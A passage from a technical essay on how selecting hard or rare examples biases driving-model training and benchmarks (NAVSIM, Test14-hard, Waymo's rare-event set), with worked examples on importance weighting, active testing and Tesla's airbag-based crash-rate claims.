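Choosing the clips on which the model was least certain did much worse than choosing at random, possibly because a model can be uncertain when several paths are equally good, and a recording of one of them then teaches it little. *ActiveAD* (2024) had already reported that traditional active-learning methods had no significant advantage over random selection. Its own method, designed for driving, used 30% of the data and matched or beat training on the full dataset.

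MOSAIC divides the pool into groups, in this case by city, and uses small pilot runs to estimate how much each group would improve the score. It models the gain from adding n clips from a group as

a × (1 − e^(−n/τ)),

where a is the most the group could ever contribute and τ sets how quickly the gains run out. It takes each new clip from the group with the largest expected gain. The first clips came from Boston and Singapore, then many from Pittsburgh, and Las Vegas contributed only near the end.

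On a second dataset, Dimlioglu and colleagues added the clips on which the model scored worst, without grouping them. This worked about as well as MOSAIC up to 800 clips but fell behind with larger budgets, though it still clearly beat random selection. As in the Waymo studies, difficult clips helped, but the training data also needed variety. The test scenes came from a curated set, so the scores don't show how any of these methods would affect ordinary driving.

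Selection helps partly by discarding repetition. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) found that they could shrink a dataset from the CARLA simulator without losing important information by dropping frames whose correct output matched that of the preceding frames. They advise against simpler rules, such as weighting frames by how rare their category is. *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports better collision results from training on selected key frames than on whole clips.

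Random data can also improve driving in rare events more than people expect. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) tested the driving model Alpamayo R1 in simulated rare events, such as work zones and encounters with unusual vehicles. The model collided in 58.8% of them. After further training on 10,000 random trajectories, it collided in 11.1%, and adding recordings of rare events reduced this to zero. Random data therefore prevented most of the collisions. The percentages are consistent with a test of only about 18 scenes, so the rare-event data may have prevented just two.

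### Why weighting may not undo the tilt

A team could try to keep the benefits of tilted data without the distortion by weighting each training example to restore its true share of driving. Bronstein and colleagues also tried this. In one set of runs, they sampled buckets more often if the model was doing badly on them, and the hardest bucket soon supplied at least 75% of the examples. The full correction multiplies each example's loss by 1/(10q), where q is its bucket's share of the sample. At q = 0.75, an example from the hardest bucket gets a weight of 0.13. The other nine buckets then average 2.8% of the sample each, and an example at that share gets a weight of 3.6.

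Without any correction, the model collided in 1.06% of random test segments, the lowest rate in the study. The rate rose to 1.47% with the square root of each weight and 1.99% with the full weights, compared with 1.50% from a random sample. Weighting wasn't always harmful, since a variant with milder sampling and an extra robustness term reached 1.16%.

In other networks, importance weights have almost no effect by the end of training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained an image classifier to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed its predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images it classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset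 Shift* (2025) reran similar experiments and reached consistent conclusions.

The reason is that a large network can eventually classify every training example correctly. Let m be the margin, a measure of how confidently the network gives the right answer for an example. Once m is large, the standard loss for that example is approximately e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)).

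A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 5.5 from the margin. This shift matters when margins are around 3 but hardly at all when they reach several hundred. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a formal theory of why the effect fades in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization and batch normalization restored some of the effect of weighting examples, but dropout did not. L2 regularization penalizes large values inside the network, which keeps margins from growing freely. Batch normalization rescales the signals between layers, and dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Example weights are therefore awkward to use, because their effect depends on settings that engineers choose for other reasons. A weight of 10 doesn't reliably make an example count ten times as much.

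In their experiment most relevant to triggers, they removed many of the images of one class from the training set. The network then assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

These results come from classifiers that fit their training data perfectly. Byrd and Lipton also tested a language model that engineers typically fine-tune for three or four passes through the data, and its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. So weights can still affect models that train briefly. The weights may have kept their effect at Waymo because the model was learning to reproduce varied driving, not to sort images into two classes.

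### Correcting the bias of active learning

Active learning uses a model to help choose its own training examples from a large pool, usually ones that look informative or surprising. The average loss on these examples tends to be higher than the average loss on the whole pool. Ordinary inverse-probability weights don't fix this, because the selection probabilities change after every pick and no example can be picked twice.

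Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights that do. Their estimate of the average loss is

(1/M) × the sum of v × L over the M chosen examples,

where L is the loss on an example and v is its weight:

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1].

- N is the number of examples in the pool, and M is the number the model picks in total.
- m is the example's place in the order of picking, from 1 to M.
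- q is the probability that the selection rule gave to this example at that step.
- N − m + 1 is the number of examples still available at that step. Multiplying it by q shows how many times more likely the pick was than a random one.
- The square bracket is the correction. It is zero for a random pick, negative for an example that the rule favored and positive for one that it disfavored.
- (N − M)/(N − m) adjusts the correction for the order of picking. It shrinks to zero as M approaches N, because a model that has picked the whole pool has no selection bias left.

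When the model picks 100 examples from a pool of 1,000, the first pick has a weight of 0.19 if it was ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be at random, and 4.6 if it was a fifth as likely.

As with a fleet's log, the estimate is correct on average only if every remaining example has some chance of being selected at every step. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking at random a small fraction of the time, which in effect builds a small random baseline into the selection.

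### When correction helps and when it hurts

Farquhar and colleagues first used their weights to estimate the loss of already trained models. The weights removed the bias, as expected from the theory. In the image experiments, the corrected estimates also varied no more than the uncorrected ones, and sometimes less, because the examples with the highest losses tended to have the lowest weights.

Using the weights during training to correct the bias clearly helped linear regression. A straight line can't fit every point, and without correction it was influenced too much by the unusual points that active learning had picked. For neural networks that classified small images, correction made no difference or made the results slightly worse, even though it removed the bias in the loss.

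Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to two errors that partly cancel. A network that overfits has partly memorized its training examples, so its loss on them is too low. Selecting hard examples raises the average loss. Suppose the true average loss is 0.30, but overfitting would reduce the loss on random training examples to 0.20. If the selected examples are hard enough to add 0.10, the uncorrected average is 0.30, which happens to be correct. Correcting only for the selection brings it back to 0.20. They therefore describe active learning as an improvised form of regularization, a way to limit overfitting.

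Their measurements fit this account. In linear regression, overfitting was small compared with the selection bias, so removing the bias helped. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the two errors were similar in size and opposite in direction. For those trained on pictures of clothing, overfitting was much larger than the selection bias, so removing the bias could do little to help.

Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested Farquhar and colleagues' explanation on a type of network that overfits less. If it were right, correction should have helped there, but it had almost no effect. Murray and colleagues think the weights remove bias but add variance, so the trained model depends more on which examples it happened to get. Linear models are rigid enough to tolerate the added variance, but flexible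 networks aren't. They also argue that the error from overfitting is a form of variance, so it adds to the total error and can't cancel a bias.

The Waymo weights fit the variance explanation well, though Bronstein and colleagues didn't test it. An average example from the easier buckets counted 27 times as much as a hard one, so a few easy segments could dominate each training step. By a standard formula, the effective size of a sample with these weights is only about 31% of its actual size.

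Whichever account is right, a skewed dataset can produce a better model while giving a false estimate of its risk. Farquhar and colleagues recommend correcting the bias in testing, where overfitting is no longer an issue, even if it is better left uncorrected in training. In Lu and colleagues' adversarial-imitation results, training on the hardest 10% of the data instead of all of it reduced failures by 42% on the hardest scenes but only from 2.48% to 2.45% on random ones. A company that tested only on the hardest scenes would report a large improvement even though the failure rate on random scenes had barely changed.

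Weights can correct such a test only if every scene had some chance of being selected. *DriveWAM* (2026) describes a training set that keeps every clip above a certain interest score and a random half of the rest. If a company built a test set by the same rule, it could restore the original proportions by counting each lower-scoring clip twice. Weights can't correct a test set that contains only the hardest tenth of driving, because it has no clips from the other nine tenths.

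## Benchmarks built from hard scenes

Researchers compare driving models on public benchmarks, which are shared sets of test scenes with a fixed scoring rule. Several well-known benchmarks contain only scenes selected for difficulty, because a test made of ordinary driving can be too easy to separate good models from bad ones. As a result, their scores can't be turned into failure rates for ordinary driving.

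### When most of the driving is straight

nuScenes, a public dataset made for tasks such as object detection, also became a common test of planning. A model predicts the car's path over the next three seconds, and researchers measure how far the prediction is from the path the human drove. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that the car was driving straight in 73.9% of the data. They tested a small network, Ego-MLP, that knows the car's own motion and a command such as "turn left" but receives no camera images. They compared it with two much larger models, UniAD and VAD, which use cameras as well as the car's motion.

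| Model | Average error | Collisions | Crossings of the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going straight at the same speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

Ego-MLP, the network without cameras, did about as well as the large models on the two usual measures, error and collisions. When Li and colleagues fed VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its planned paths hardly changed. The last column, a measure they added, shows Ego-MLP leaving the road more often. The scoring was therefore part of the problem, along with the choice of scenes.

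### NAVSIM removes the trivial scenes

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that changes both. Its scenes come from 120 hours of annotated driving. The model sees one moment and commits to a path for the next four seconds, while other road users follow their recorded movements. The score for the scene is

(no collision) × (stays on the road) × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12,

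where each term runs from 0 to 1. Hitting another road user or leaving the road reduces the whole score to zero.

To choose the scenes, the team scored two reference drivers on every candidate. One holds its speed and heading constant, and the other follows the path the human drove. The team dropped scenes where the constant-speed driver scored above 0.8, because they are nearly trivial, and scenes where the human scored below 0.8, mainly to remove annotation errors. This left 103,288 samples for training and 12,146 for testing, according to *SparseWAM* (2026).

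The constant-speed driver's average fell from 79% on the unfiltered data to 22% on the filtered data. A network given only the car's motion and a navigation command scored 65.6%, while every model with cameras scored over 83%. The filter therefore worked, since models without camera input could no longer match those with it.

The human's average rose from 91% to 95%, partly because the rule leaves no scene with a human score below 0.8. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) lists a model called DriveZero at 94.8%, the same as the human driver. But the human scores 100% for avoiding collisions, 100% for staying on the road and 87.5% for progress, while DriveZero scores 99.0%, 99.2% and 93.1%. DriveZero collides in at least 1% of the scenes, which would be a very high rate for a human driver even in difficult scenes, and makes up for it by getting further in the others.

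### Test14-hard keeps one planner's worst scenes

Test14-hard uses nuPlan, a simulator that gives planners a map and the true positions of other road users. Cheng, Chen and colleagues built the benchmark to study rare situations (*Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, 2023). They ran PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, on 100 scenes from each of 14 types, such as turns and lane changes. They kept the 20 scenes of each type on which it scored worst, for a total of 280 out of 1,400. For comparison, they also drew 20 scenes of each type at random.

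The scores in the table are out of 100. PlanTF is the team's planner, which learned by imitating human driving. Other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the planner's car.

| Planner | Recorded traffic, random scenes | Recorded traffic, hard scenes | Reactive traffic, random scenes | Reactive traffic, hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 90.1 | 65.1 | 91.6 | 75.2 |
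| PDM-Hybrid | 90.2 | 66.0 | 91.6 | 75.8 |
| PlanTF | 86.5 | 72.7 | 80.6 | 61.7 |
| GameFormer | 80.8 | 66.6 | 79.3 | 68.8 |

With recorded traffic, PlanTF scores below PDM-Closed on random scenes and well above it on hard ones. Cheng and colleagues concluded that rule-based methods "struggle to generalize in long-tail situations". But they had chosen the hard scenes because PDM-Closed scored low on them, so some of its decline was inevitable. PDM-Closed lost 25 points from the random set to the hard set and its close variant PDM-Hybrid lost 24, while the other planners in the study lost between 12 and 20.

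With reactive traffic, PDM-Closed lost 16 points, which is not unusual, but it still beat PlanTF on the hard scenes by more than 13 points. This would make sense if the team had chosen the scenes using recorded traffic, because a planner won't necessarily fail in the same scenes when other cars make room for it.

Researchers still use Test14-hard, and the reversal persists with newer planners. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) compares seven planners on Val14, an ordinary nuPlan test, and six of them on Test14-hard. With recorded traffic, PDM-Closed ranks third of seven on Val14 with 92.8 and last of six on Test14-hard with 65.1. One of Look's own planners, assembled from textbook methods, scores 90.0 on Val14 and 75.3 on Test14-hard. Look points out that Test14-hard was built from scenes where PDM-Closed did poorly.

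Some of those scenes are hard because PDM-Closed follows its lane and can't change to another. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a rule-based planner that can change lanes and scores 80.5 on Test14-hard with reactive traffic, 5.3 points above PDM-Closed. The paper attributes the gap to lane changes and replanning, not to "sophisticated reasoning". A scene that only requires moving around a stopped car counts as hard here, though it may be easy for most planners.

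A test with hand-designed scenes gives a different ranking. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) modified nuPlan scenes to include construction zones, jaywalkers and similar hazards. PDM-Closed's score dropped from 92 on Val14 to 42 on the modified scenes. Its competitors also did poorly on them, and PDM-Closed still came first.

### Waymo's search for rare events

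Filtering an existing dataset can't supply events that the dataset never captured. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of NAVSIM in *WOD-E2E*, which describes a Waymo test set drawn from a far larger collection of driving. They define eleven categories, including construction, cyclists, cut-ins and debris. Most have written rules that describe events such as a cyclist losing control nearby or an emergency vehicle blocking the road. A program applies these rules to automatic labels of the objects, map and movements in each recording. For one category, the team used Google's Gemini model to search for unusual objects.

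In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the rules selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of that, leaving 0.03% of the driving. The published set has 4,021 segments: 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing.

The 30% is a hit rate, like the braking trigger's 22% in SHRP 2, so it doesn't measure how many events the rules missed. Such events may therefore make up more than 0.03% of real driving.

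Waymo had people rate three possible five-second paths for each scene from 0 to 10, instead of simulating collisions. A model that stays close to a rated path gets that path's rating, and the score declines with distance to a minimum of 4. The ratings can account for hazards such as a flock of birds, for which time to collision is hard to calculate. The best method described in Xu and colleagues' paper scored 7.986. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports 8.135 on the hidden test, compared with 8.079 for the previous best published method.

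That overall score is the average of eleven category scores, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Waymo provides no matching set of ordinary scenes, so the benchmark can't show whether a model that improves on debris and cut-ins gets worse at routine driving.

### Two equal planners

Suppose two equally good planners each fail in 50 of 1,000 scenes and share 10 of those failures. If a researcher builds a hard test from the first planner's 50 failures, the first planner passes none of the scenes, while the second fails only the 10 shared ones and passes the other 40, or 80%.

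The same thing can happen when a company builds a test from its software's past failures. If the two planners are last year's version and this year's, the new version appears to have fixed 80% of the problems, even though it fails as often as before. The test correctly shows that 40 old failures are gone, but it contains none of the 40 new ones.

Using both planners' failures makes the comparison between them fair. Together they failed in 90 scenes, and each passes 40 of them. But a third planner that also fails in 50 of the 1,000 scenes could share 10 failures with each of the others, including two that all three share. It would then fail only 18 of the 90 scenes and pass 72. The pooled test therefore overrates any new planner that fails mostly in other scenes, relative to the two used to build it.

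### A controlled test in language tasks

Researchers selected the scenes in Test14-hard with only one planner, so they can't see how the ranking would change with another. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that experiment with language models. It used four datasets, two on whether one sentence follows from another and two with multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Each of 18 models took a turn as the "adversary" that determined which questions were hard, and the researchers then tested all 18 on the questions that remained.

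Their filter, adapted from a method called AFLite, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the adversary on a small part of the training data and use it to turn every question into a list of numbers.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers on random portions of the training questions, using only those numbers.
3. Remove every test question that at least 75% of the classifiers answer correctly.
4. Remove the easiest training questions too, and repeat until there are few left to remove.

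The team repeated both the fine-tuning and the filtering with different random seeds and averaged the results. The models under test were trained separately from the adversaries, so each was tested on questions that had been hard for a related model.

Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for almost every model. On MNLI, one of the sentence datasets, most models scored between 80 and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. The models' ranking also changed with the adversary. A model built from the same pretrained model as the adversary usually fell several places and never rose. This matches the pattern for PDM-Closed and PDM-Hybrid.

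Some of the reshuffling is probably noise. When all 18 models score between 35 and 45%, a few questions can move a model several places. But noise would raise a model's rank about as often as it lowered it, so it can't explain why models related to the adversary consistently fell in rank.

The filter also favored questions with disputed answers. Five people had labeled each MNLI question, and their average agreement was 88.5% on the full set and 73.2% on the set chosen by the strongest adversary. Some of these questions may be difficult, but others may be ambiguous or mislabeled. Selecting driving scenes by low scores carries the same risk. On nuPlan with recorded traffic, a replay of the human's drive scored 94.0 on random scenes but only 86.0 on Test14-hard. NAVSIM's minimum human score guards against this, but it also excludes real situations that the human handled badly.

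Phang and colleagues found similar signs in ANLI, a dataset for which people wrote questions to fool a particular model, called the adversary. In the second and third rounds the adversary was RoBERTa-Large, which scored well below chance, while most other models scored near chance. The evidence here is more limited because few such datasets exist. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary's score to judge a dataset's difficulty. Combining several adversaries might spread the disadvantage more evenly, but it wouldn't remove the disputed questions.

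### What hard scenes reveal

Researchers still have reason not to rely on random scenes alone, because hard scenes can show differences between planners more clearly. Suppose one planner fails in 1% of driving and another in 2%, and all the failures occur in the hardest tenth. In 1,000 random scenes, they would fail about 10 and 20 times. If the two counts are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of about 5, so a gap of 10 is weak evidence. In 1,000 scenes from the hardest tenth, they would fail about 100 and 200 times, a gap of 100 with a standard deviation of about 16.

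Published scores show the same widening. ReCogDrive and CLOVER, two models that drive from camera images, are about 4 points apart on NAVSIM's standard test (90.8 and 94.5) and about 23 points apart on navhard, a more difficult NAVSIM test. *SparseWAM* reports a navhard score of 25.7 for ReCogDrive, and *CLOVER* (2026) reports 48.3 for CLOVER. Different teams reported these figures, and navhard also tests each model from altered starting positions, so scene selection isn't the only cause of the wider gap.

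Researchers can also choose hard scenes without running a planner. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) argue that a planner can do well on Val14 just by following its lane and checking for collisions. They scored Waymo recordings by properties such as how many vehicles crossed the car's path, how many were within 40 meters, and how long the time to collision stayed below three seconds. They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring scenes and drew another 1,000 at random from the same data.

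PDM-Closed scored 63.9 on the random scenes and 24.1 on the interactive scenes, while a planner trained by reinforcement learning scored 58.1 and 45.1. Distelzweig and colleagues repeated the test with eight kinds of simulated traffic. The learned planner won every time on the interactive scenes, while each planner won four times on the random scenes. These results are much better evidence of a weakness in PDM-Closed than its score on Test14-hard, because nobody used its failures to pick the interactive scenes.

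A rule based on scene properties still isn't neutral. This one halves a scene's score unless reaching the goal requires a turn or a lane change, which favors scenes that PDM-Closed can't complete. That is a reasonable choice if lane changes matter, and readers can see it in the formula and disagree with it. When scenes are selected because a planner failed on them, readers can't see which scene properties the selection favors.

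### Active testing

A test can favor hard scenes and still estimate the overall failure rate if every scene has a known chance of selection. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) developed this idea for cases where labels are too expensive to collect for the whole pool of test examples. At each step, they give every remaining unlabeled example a probability of being picked, draw one using those probabilities, label it and record its probability. They then average the losses using the weights that Farquhar and colleagues had derived for active learning.

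The best choice is to make each probability proportional to the model's loss on that example. To see why, suppose the pool has N examples and the tester draws only one, with probability q and loss L. The weighted estimate is then

L / (N × q).

If q equals L divided by the total loss of the pool, the L cancels and the estimate is the total loss divided by N, which is the exact average whichever example the tester drew. Nobody knows the losses in advance, so Kossen and colleagues predict them with a second model, called a surrogate. They also give every example a minimum probability, which keeps the weights from becoming very large when the surrogate is wrong.

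The surrogate should make different mistakes from the model under test. In one experiment with a network trained on only 250 images of clothing, picking examples by the network's own uncertainty gave worse estimates than picking them at random. The network had very low uncertainty on some of its worst errors. A random forest, a much simpler model, was the best surrogate in that experiment. In larger image tests with groups of networks as surrogates, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two datasets and about half as many on a third. Without the weights, the estimates were clearly too high.

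A simplified version for driving shows both the benefit and the risk. A planner fails in 50 of 1,000 scenes. Engineers suspect that 200 of the scenes are hard, and those 200 include 40 of the failures. They can test only 100 scenes.

| Suspect scenes tested | Other scenes tested | Unweighted failure rate | Weighted estimate of total failures | Typical error from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 5% | 50 | 19 |
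| 50 | 50 | 11% | 50 | 16 |
| 80 | 20 | 16% | 50 | 21 |
| 100 | 0 | 20% | 40 | 6 |

An even split gives the most accurate of the three unbiased estimates. A random sample would need about 160 scenes to match it. Testing 80 suspect scenes and 20 others is slightly less accurate than a random sample of 100, because each failure among the 20 adds 40 to the estimated total. Testing only suspect scenes gives the estimate that varies least, but it always misses the 10 failures among the other scenes.

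The same approach could repair Test14-hard. For each type of scene, researchers could keep PDM-Closed's 20 worst scenes, add 20 drawn at random from the other 80, and count each of the added scenes four times. The weighted average would then be an unbiased estimate of any planner's score on all 1,400 scenes, including PDM-Closed's own. The choice of planner used to select the worst scenes would affect only how precise the estimates are. Researchers could still report scores on the 20 worst scenes of each type separately.

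*Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022), a later paper on the same problem, notes that these methods usually assume labeling takes most of the resources. That assumption fits Waymo's test, where people must rate paths for every scene, better than nuPlan, where a computer does the scoring. The estimate also covers only the pool the tester draws from, so if a fleet's triggers filled that pool, the estimate leaves out every failure that no trigger recorded.

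## Tesla crash rates counted by airbag deployment

Tesla's published crash rates also depend on a trigger. The company counts a "major collision" when a crash fires an airbag or another single-use restraint, such as the explosive charge that tightens a seat belt. Since 2025 it has claimed on this basis that its driver-assistance software makes driving seven to ten times safer than it is for the average American driver. Much of that advantage comes from using a lower threshold to count other drivers' crashes.

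### Which crashes reach Tesla

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, examined Tesla's crash reporting while investigating Autopilot. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that a Tesla reports a crash over the cellular network if it has coverage and its antenna is undamaged. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that deploy an airbag or similar device, but airbags deployed in only 18% of the crashes US police recorded in 2021. NHTSA also found that Tesla's telemetry had missed some crashes that happened with Autopilot on, and it concluded that the true crash rate was uncertain.

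The airbag threshold leaves out mild crashes, and the count can also miss some of the worst ones if a broken antenna stops the car from sending data. Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data (Koopman, 2025, *New Tesla FSD safety data*). A few missing reports would hardly change a rate based on hundreds of airbag crashes, but they could considerably change a death rate, which Tesla doesn't publish.

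Telemetry can also make Tesla look worse than its competitors. Most of the other carmakers NHTSA questioned learn of crashes mainly from customer claims, so they may never hear of a crash that a Tesla would report automatically. For this reason, NHTSA studied how individual crashes happened as well as how many were reported.

### Airbags compared with tow trucks

Suppose two identical drivers each have three crashes that end with a tow truck, and an airbag fires in one of the three. If an analyst counts the first driver's crashes by airbag and the second driver's by tow truck, the first driver has one crash and the second has three. The first looks three times safer. In general,

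observed ratio = true ratio × ratio of inclusion probabilities.

Here the true ratio is the average driver's crash rate divided by Tesla's. The last term is the chance that an average driver's crash is counted, divided by the chance that a Tesla's crash is counted. For the identical drivers, the observed ratio is 1 × (1 ÷ ⅓) = 3.

In July 2025, Tesla's chief financial officer first claimed that its cars were ten times safer with the software on. Reuters found this mismatch in the claim: Tesla had counted its own crashes when an airbag deployed, but other cars' crashes when a vehicle was towed. The federal data Tesla used also record airbag deployment, so Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes for both groups. The advantage fell to about three times, and two other researchers checked the result.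 The mismatch had therefore inflated the advantage by a factor of about 3.3, slightly more than the remaining advantage itself.

Even the factor of three doesn't isolate the software's effect, because the average Tesla is 4.1 years old, the average American vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars of every make have features that prevent crashes. The original claim also combined FSD with Autopilot, which people use mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Tesla removed Autopilot from the calculation in November 2025 and lowered its claim to seven times, but kept the comparison with tow-away crashes. According to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an analyst's newsletter critical of the company, Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions by November 2026.

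### Tesla's defense of the tow-away data

Tesla explains its choice on its website, where it says it considered three federal databases. One covers all police-reported crashes, about 72% of which caused only property damage, and another covers only fatal crashes. The third covers crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, and Tesla considers these the closest match in severity to its own major collisions.

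That is probably right if the choice is between whole databases. Airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes, so comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes would make identical drivers look 5.6 times safer. But Tesla could have selected the airbag crashes from within a database, as Benedetti did.

Two points do count in Tesla's favor. First, its major collisions include some in which only a seat-belt tightener fired, so federal airbag crashes are a slightly narrower category and the corrected factor of three may be a little low. Second, Tesla's oldest cars, which lack features such as automatic emergency braking, had one major collision per 1.6 million highway miles in 2025. Tesla's national highway figure, as quoted by Koopman, is one tow-away crash per 1.5 million miles. If old Teslas crash about as often as other old cars, and the threshold inflates the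 comparison threefold, they should have gone about three times as far between counted crashes as the national average. The inflation may be smaller than Reuters found, or old Teslas may crash more than other cars do.

The federal airbag records are stronger evidence because they measure the threshold directly. Tesla's national highway figure is partly an estimate. The federal sources don't separate highways from other roads in a way that matches Tesla's data, so the company split the national rate in the proportions it saw among its own manually driven cars. It also estimated the national rate of minor collisions from the ratio of minor to major collisions in its own fleet, so the claim about minor collisions is not an independent check on the claim about major ones.

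### Comparing Teslas with Teslas

Tesla considers a comparison within its own fleet the most direct, because the same telemetry records crashes with FSD on and off. If a crash is equally likely to be counted either way, the inclusion probabilities cancel. Tesla's *Article 39*, an evidence dashboard prepared for European regulators, gives the figures for North America from January to October 2025. Tesla spent several months auditing them with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. The table compares major collisions per million miles for FSD on Tesla's newer computer and for manual driving in cars with active safety features.

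| Type of road | Major collisions with FSD | Rate with FSD | Rate with manual driving | Manual rate ÷ FSD rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 1.8 |
| Arterial (main through road) | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 3.2 |
| Urban collector (busier town street) | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 2.0 |
| Local access (residential street) | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 1.7 |

Across all roads, the manual crash rate is 2.5 times the FSD rate. But 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. If FSD had the same mix of roads as manual driving and kept its current crash rate on each type, the ratio would be 1.9. Koopman had already calculated a ratio of 1.8 for highways from Tesla's November 2025 report.

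The dashboard also allows a rough test of whether the airbag threshold biases the comparison between FSD and manual driving. Tesla records a minor collision when an impact changes the car's speed by at least 8 kilometers per hour within 150 milliseconds without firing a restraint. If crashes with FSD were milder than manual ones, a smaller share of them would be major. The share, calculated from Tesla's daily averages, is 25% in both groups. The threshold therefore doesn't seem to favor FSD, at least among recorded crashes. Both groups omit impacts below 8 kilometers per hour and crashes whose telemetry was lost.

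Manually driven Teslas with active safety features have major collisions at a third to half the rate of Tesla's oldest cars, depending on the road. The two groups may have different kinds of drivers, but the gap suggests that a newer car alone could account for most of the threefold advantage that Benedetti calculated.

The remaining factor of 1.9 is harder to interpret, because drivers choose when to switch FSD on. Tesla acknowledges that its comparison doesn't adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the maneuvers. Koopman cites reports that FSD turns off in sun glare, so those miles count as manual, and glare is dangerous for human drivers too. Suppose one mile in ten is ten times as dangerous as the rest, and people always drive it themselves. The average manual mile, over all conditions, would then be 1.9 times as dangerous as the average FSD mile even if FSD made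 no difference to safety. This example is extreme, but a milder version could explain much of the gap.

Tesla could largely solve this problem by giving free FSD to a random half of the owners who don't have it, then comparing the two halves' crash rates over all their miles, whether FSD is on or off. The result would then not depend on which miles people choose to drive with FSD.

### Five seconds or thirty

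An analyst also has to decide whether to count a crash as FSD's if the system switched off shortly before impact. Tesla does so if FSD was on at any point in the five seconds before the crash. Tesla says this window allows for the time a driver needs to recognize a hazard and take control. The federal reporting order uses 30 seconds, so a crash ten seconds after FSD switches off counts as FSD's under the federal rule but as manual under Tesla's.

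NHTSA's Autopilot investigation provides some evidence of how much the window matters. NHTSA identified 55 crashes in which the car drifted out of its lane after the driver had apparently turned off the automatic steering by accident, usually by pushing on the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of the 55 (78%), the crash came less than five seconds after the override, so Tesla's window would include those crashes but could miss the other 12.

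If Tesla's window missed 22% of all FSD crashes, the inclusion probability would be 0.78 and the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. The missed crashes would be counted as manual, but this would hardly change the manual total of over 12,000 major collisions. The estimate is probably too pessimistic, because crashes involving accidental overrides are only one kind, and in many others the system is still on at impact.

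A longer window can include crashes that FSD did not cause. If a driver leaves the highway, switches FSD off and hits another car 20 seconds later, FSD may have had nothing to do with it. That is acceptable for NHTSA, which uses the reports to look for defects and can investigate each one. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) justifies the 30 seconds by saying they allow for the handover between car and driver and for drivers' confusion about which of them is in control. For a crash rate, Tesla could publish the number of crashes by seconds since FSD switched off. If crashes were more frequent between five and 30 seconds than in ordinary manual driving on the same roads, the excess would be a fair estimate of what the shorter window misses.

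### How severity distorts causes

Using the same threshold on both sides makes crash rates comparable, but data limited to severe crashes can still mislead researchers about what causes those crashes. Dufournet, Lanoy and colleagues (2016), in *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology*, examined a common method called responsibility analysis. Researchers who have no random sample of drivers on the road compare drivers who caused severe crashes with drivers who were in severe crashes but not at fault. They assume the drivers not at fault are typical of all drivers on the road.

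The assumption fails for alcohol because drunk drivers tend to drive faster, and speed makes a crash more severe no matter who caused it. Drunk drivers are therefore overrepresented even among the innocent drivers in severe crashes, which makes alcohol look less dangerous than it is.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 drivers on the road are drunk, and that drunk drivers cause 100 severe crashes while sober drivers cause 50. The odds ratio, calculated as for near-crashes, is (100 × 900) / (50 × 100) = 18. Now suppose that the researchers have data only on severe crashes, and that a drunk driver's speed doubles the chance that a crash is severe. The innocent drivers in their data then include 20 drunk drivers for every 90 sober ones. The odds ratio becomes (100 × 90) / (50 × 20) = 9, half the true value.

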